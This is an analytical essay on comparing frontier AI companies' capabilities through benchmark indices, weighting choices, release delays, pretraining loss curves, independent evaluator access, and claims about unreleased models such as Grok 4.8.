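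### The case for combining tests

Each test has quirks that favour some models, and averaging over many tests reduces their effect. Suppose the quirks of a single test typically shift a model's score by 6 points. If the quirks of 16 tests are independent, the typical error of the average is 6/√16, or 1.5 points.

Tests often share quirks, however. Several coding benchmarks may all favour the same company's training methods. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two tests, the typical error of an average of *k* tests is:

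6 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

With 16 tests and *r* = 0.3, the error is 3.5 points. Adding more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 3.3, so variety matters more than the number of tests.

The main justification for using a single number is that scores on different tests are closely related. Ho and colleagues used R² to measure how well the index explained the scores on each benchmark. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score. The average R² was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

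The index also predicted METR's time horizons, which are not part of it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the index to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath had a higher R², at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

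A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers the index to the time horizon as a measure of general ability, because the index draws on more varied data. That preference is reasonable for ranking companies, but a buyer who wants to know how long a model can work on a programming task would learn more from the time horizon.

### Who chooses the tests and the units

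Which models lead an index depends partly on which tests are in it. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without adding any new questions. Google DeepMind funded their work and employs two of the five researchers, so a company whose models are ranked by the index had a part in its design. Epoch AI describes the published index as its own independent product and makes the code public.

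Other people would choose other tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and trading. They left out government and real estate because they wanted fields where the strongest models would be worth their price. That choice suits an investor better than a civil servant. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although they considered it bad at software engineering. The test is small, with an average of about 19 tasks per field. If each task is marked only as pass or fail, a score near 50% in one field has a standard error of more than 11 percentage points.

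The units are arbitrary as well. A model with an ECI of 174 is not twice as good as one with 87, and zero has no special meaning. If Epoch AI had put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and GPT-5 at 200, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra would have been 25 points instead of 5. The yearly rise would have been 70 points instead of 14, so the lead would still have been about four months. Converting points into time avoids this part of the problem.

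It doesn't remove the deeper objection that equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability. Epoch AI thinks a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one. Another formula could stretch the top of the scale and compress the bottom while keeping every model in the same order. This wouldn't change which company is ahead, but it might change whose latest jump was bigger.

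One response is to tie the scale to something familiar. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, Fable 5.2's lead meant it could handle tasks about twice as long as GPT-6 Astra could, but the relationship comes from much weaker models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) builds the link into its method by estimating the difficulty of individual tasks from models' results, then anchoring that scale to the time people take. This reduces the need for costly and noisy human timings.

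Human time is a natural unit, but people and models find different things hard. The blog post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and near chance on tests like GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale has to rank one test as harder than the other, so it will be wrong for one of the two groups. The post instead uses four scales for different skills.

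### How weights can reverse an order

Companies' models have uneven strengths too. On Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, but it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software index. A specialised model can score low on a general index. DeepSeek Coder 33B, an early model built for programming, has a general ECI of 95.6, slightly below the 96.0 of LLaMA-7B, a general model with about a fifth as many weights.

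The choice of weights can determine which model ranks first. In an invented example, model P scores 80 on coding and 60 on mathematics, and model Q scores 65 and 72.

| Weight on coding | Weight on mathematics | Model P | Model Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 74.0 | 67.1 | P by 6.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 70.0 | 68.5 | P by 1.5 |
| 30% | 70% | 66.0 | 69.9 | Q by 3.9 |

If *w* is the weight on coding, P's total is 60 + 20*w* and Q's is 72 − 7*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 12/27, or about 44%. P leads above that weight and Q leads below it.

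This can happen even if nobody sets the weights openly. Suppose an index takes a plain average of one coding test and one mathematics test, and P leads by 1.5 points. If its makers split the mathematics test into two halves, and each model scores the same on each half as it did on the whole test, the average now covers three tests and Q leads by 69.7 to 66.7. The ECI is more complicated than a plain average, but its weights also depend on which tests exist and how much information each provides.

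The ranking of two models holds under any weighting only when one is at least as good as the other at every skill. Otherwise, a tester can publish the separate scores and the weight at which the lead switches, and buyers can apply weights that match their own work. For someone choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 mainly for programming, the first figure to consider is Fable 5.1's 3-point lead on the software index. That lead may be uncertain, because Epoch AI requires only two usable benchmarks for a software score.

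## Comparing companies when their best models are unreleased

A ranking of public models compares the models people can use on a given day. It may not rank their developers correctly, because the leading companies don't release their best models as soon as training ends.

Companies release models on staggered dates. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 through later training in the same batch, but released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. In October, outsiders could test only Opus 5.5, the weaker of the two. A company may also sell a smaller model than its best one because the smaller model costs less to run for millions of customers.

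Some models go only to chosen customers or testers. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, Epoch AI had no official score for it, so Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had to rely on other people's estimates. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated its score by eye from Anthropic's own chart at about 161, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Outsiders therefore had a rough figure for Anthropic's restricted model, but none for any models its rivals were holding back.

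### An example with dates

The following dates and scores are invented. Company A releases each model a month after training ends, and company B waits six months.

| Model | Training ends | Public release | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | February 1 | August 1 | 158 |
| A1 | March 1 | April 1 | 160 |
| B2 | June 1 | December 1 | 168 |
| A2 | July 1 | August 1 | 165 |
| A3 | November 1 | December 1 | 170 |

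On August 15 the best public models are A2 and B1, so A leads by 7 points. But B has already finished B2, which is unreleased, and A has nothing better than A2, so B leads by 3 points when unreleased models are counted. If scores rise by 14 points a year, as they do on Epoch AI's index, A's public lead is six months and B's lead with unreleased models is about two and a half months.

B keeps its private lead from June 1 until November 1, when A finishes A3. On December 1 both companies release their new models, and A is ahead by 2 points. Someone who followed only the public rankings would think A had led continuously since August.

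If two companies improve at the same rate of *r* points a year, and one takes *d* months longer to release its models, the public comparison understates the slower company by about:

*r* × *d* / 12

With *r* at 14 and *d* at 5, the correction is 5.8 points, which would cut A's August lead from 7 points to about 1. B was actually ahead by 3 points. The correction falls short because companies improve in jumps, when a model is ready, rather than gradually.

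The formula is still useful for deciding how large a public lead must be before it is good evidence about the companies. If delays range from four to twelve months, two companies' delays could differ by eight months, which corresponds to about 9 points. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra was only 5 points, so it was good evidence about the two models but weak evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What the two companies have disclosed

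Employees who described stronger unreleased models gave no figures, but Anthropic published some in December 2026. 凤凰网 reported the scores below, which are on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Claude model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Public by December 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 | Yes |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 | No |
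| Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 | Yes |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 | No |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 | Yes |
| Internal model | November | 186.3 | No |

Anthropic already had a better model than Fable 5.2 in September, two months before Fable 5.2 came out. By November, its best private model scored 6.9 points higher on AECI than its best public one. AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), so the gap equals just under three months of progress. Epoch AI uses a different scale, on which Fable 5.2 scores 174. Subtracting that from the internal model's AECI score of 186.3 would make the gap look nearly twice as large.

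The gap hasn't always been so wide. dprkay examined an earlier chart in which METR plotted unnamed Claude models beside public ones. Two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thought each unnamed model and its public counterpart were versions of the same pretrained model.

Anthropic's chart also includes OpenAI's public models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, 3 points below Fable 5.2, whereas Epoch AI found the two roughly level. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, which could easily account for the 3-point difference. Subtracting GPT-6.2 Astra's score from the November internal model's and reporting that Anthropic leads by 9.9 points would be a worse mistake, because it compares Anthropic's best private model with OpenAI's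 best public one.

OpenAI's unreleased model from November has no score on the chart because Anthropic has no index data for it. OpenAI has published only the model's pretraining loss, which is 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Any ranking of the two companies' private models therefore depends on what can be inferred from a loss figure.

### Two loss curves in different units

A base model with a lower loss is better at predicting the next token. A loss of 0.732 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.732, or 48%, for the correct token.

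Pachocki published OpenAI's curve on November 22 to support a proposal that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve on December 4. The figures below come from 凤凰网, except the first two for OpenAI, which come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

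| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Internal, November 2026 | 0.732 | Internal, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The losses in the table can't be compared directly between companies, because each company measured loss on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict than other code, for example because it repeats standard phrases. Comparing them directly would lead to the absurd conclusion that Claude 1, from March 2023, was far ahead of the best model OpenAI had in November 2026.

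The companies also divide text into tokens differently, which affects loss because loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so that −ln *p* adds up to 300 for both. If one company's software divides the passage into 400 tokens, its model's loss is 300/400, or 0.75. If the other's divides it into 300 tokens, its model's loss is 1.00, although both models predicted the passage equally well. The same problem may arise within OpenAI's own curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divided text into tokens.

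According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's view is that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes his view as comparing only the shapes, which is safer because slopes also depend on the units. In the tokens example, if both models improved by the same amount, until the total was 270, one company's loss would fall by 0.075 and the other's by 0.10. The sound comparison is between a company's recent slope and its own earlier slope, since changing the units multiplies both by the same number.

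On these figures, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months to the November internal model, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. That ratio is approximate because it uses only the end points. If most of the drop before Mythos Preview came early in 2026, the decline sped up earlier and by more. Among public models alone, the loss has fallen by 0.013 since April, or about 0.022 a year, hardly faster than before.

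### METR's analysis of OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's curve bends much more sharply. Cotra and colleagues at METR fitted two straight lines to the public models and let the data determine where they met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This sevenfold speed-up is very uncertain, and the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

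METR left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit, but the fitted rates help to interpret that model's loss. The 0.029 gap in loss between the internal model and GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken about 16 months to close at the old rate, but takes a little over two months at the new one. Both companies therefore seem to have private models two or three months ahead of their own public ones, although one estimate is based on loss and the other on an index.

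A steep slope does not mean that a company is ahead. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before a model code-named Spud, which arrived around March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power that was already available. The slope would then be steep partly because OpenAI was catching up, and would flatten once it had caught up.

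thezvi's reading of the chart fits that explanation. It shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and the rapid improvement begins with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different possibility, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text to test on. Independent measurements on other text could settle the matter, and OpenAI would have to run them or let somebody else do so.

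Capability scores did not start rising faster to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 note in which METR suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A base model can improve greatly at predicting the next token without improving as much at tasks where it writes thousands of tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

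Extrapolating a company's capability trend to estimate its hidden models is also risky. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, separated the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Someone who extrapolated from Anthropic's own record in mid-2025 would have underestimated its models.

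### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection to loss is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. OpenAI's own models are his best evidence.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicted text better, but it scored 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, which had almost equal losses but scored 22 points apart. At 14 points a year, 22 points is about 19 months of progress.

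Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower.

The index scores come from Anthropic, which was arguing against a rival's proposal. They look sound for the models that can be checked, since o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1 on Epoch AI's index.

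Independent work on open-weight models supports this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how quickly reasoning models gain capability when their base models are equally good at prediction. Their index scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether prediction was tested on code, web pages or a mixture. So roughly half of the progress in these models came from something other than better prediction by their base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

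Loss is still informative. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, a company can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and Kaplan himself considers it an excellent research tool. Pachocki observes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. For comparing companies, though, OpenAI's loss of 0.732 shows only that it has a better base model than the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't show how capable the new model will be once OpenAI has finished training it.

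A common test would remove some of these difficulties. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble one dataset for all the frontier companies. None of the companies could have trained on the text, and the tester should divide each model's total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. This would make it possible to rank base models, but not finished ones.

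Companies could also manipulate the result. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. A company that wanted to stay under a limit might do something subtler. Kaplan adds that making loss look worse does a company almost no harm, because customers don't pay for low loss, whereas making a capability score look worse usually means selling a worse product. Without a limit, a company has more reason to make its loss look good.

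### Outside testers with early access

An outside tester can avoid these problems by running the unreleased model itself. What the public learns then depends on which other models the tester had access to and how much it is allowed to publish.

Britain's AISI has tested two versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. McFadyen and colleagues ran the newer version through one of these, a 32-step range called The Last Ones, using almost the same procedure as for four other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

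This is much better evidence than a company's own chart, because the tester was independent and used similar conditions for both companies' models. It supports the claim that in spring 2026 Anthropic had a model that was better at these attacks than the OpenAI models AISI had tested. Those OpenAI models were all public, so the result doesn't support the broader claim that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in cybersecurity. It also matters which of the two versions of Mythos Preview a result describes, because a company may keep training a model after the first test.

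The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. That December, it and the British institute published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, with Anthropic's public Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the comparisons. An outsider can conclude from the agreements alone only that American officials may have seen a model. A published test also provides a comparison, but again it is between one company's new model and another's older one.

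In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The companies looked for behaviour such as flattering users, inventing facts and helping with misuse. A rival has little reason to hide a model's faults, so the results were a useful check on what each company reported about itself. But the tests weren't designed to measure which models were more capable. All the models tested, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, were also already public, so outsiders learned nothing about the models that either company was holding back.

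凤凰网 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They would test the unreleased models most likely to speed up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting some days after a frontier model finishes training before first using it in research on AI capabilities, to leave time for such tests.

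Embedded evaluators could see nearly everything an outsider would need to rank the two companies, but the public benefit depends on what they are allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October study, so dprkay had to work from a chart of models called "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early". A ranking would require the same evaluators, or at least the same tests, at both companies at about the same time. The evaluators could publish the size of the gap without revealing the models' names, sizes or training methods.

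### Judging a claim about an unreleased model

On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops Grok, wrote that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports the remark and his prediction that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Someone might cite the remark as proof that Anthropic is ahead of SpaceXAI.

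The remark compares two models without giving a task, score or settings. A model that is worse on average can still be better at some things or good value for its price, so the remark can establish at most an overall impression. Only one of the models was public, so outsiders could not test the other.

Musk is in a good position to compare the models because he has access to Grok 4.8 and anyone can use Opus 5.5. He has a commercial interest in saying the opposite, so his admission is more believable than praise for his own model would be. However, lowering expectations for Grok 4.8 can also benefit him by making Grok 5 sound more impressive.

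Earlier, in August, he promoted two results for Grok 4.6. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) describes a tie at 59 points on an Artificial Analysis index of tasks that need tools and many steps. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reports a score of 70.8% on that coding test, against 70.5% for Claude Fable 5. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to show much. The difference in cost, $2.81 a task against $17.32, is better evidence, but it concerns value for money.

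By September Musk was more cautious. 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that he put Grok 4.7 about level with Claude Opus 5.0, which Grok 4.6 had already tied in the August index. Either Grok 4.7 was little better than its predecessor, or the index had overrated Grok 4.6. He also expected Grok 4.9, not Grok 4.8, to reach the level of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. His November remark is consistent with this, so it probably reflects a settled view.

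The state of Grok 4.8 in November is less certain. Musk had said in September that the 2.5-trillion-weight model would finish training that week. He may have been judging a version that still needed reinforcement learning. Later training can add ten points to a model's score without changing its loss, as it did for the Sonnet models. Once Grok 4.8 is released, third-party scores for the released version should replace his remark.

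Comparing the companies requires knowing whether each model was its owner's best. Opus 5.5 was not Anthropic's best, since Fable 5.2 had come out the day before and scored 2 points higher on Anthropic's index. By the end of the month, the company also had a private model 8.9 points above Opus 5.5. If Musk was right about Grok 4.8, it was behind a model that Anthropic had already passed. SpaceXAI would then be level or ahead only if it had a model much better than Grok 4.8. The obvious candidate is Grok 5, but Musk said it would pass Opus 5.5, which suggests that it had not done so yet.

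SpaceXAI was therefore very probably behind Anthropic in overall capability in November 2026. We can't infer from the remark how far behind it was, or anything about OpenAI or Google. If Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 in February 2027, as Musk predicted, it will have beaten a model released five months earlier. Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year, or 12 points in five months, so SpaceXAI could still be behind even if the prediction comes true.
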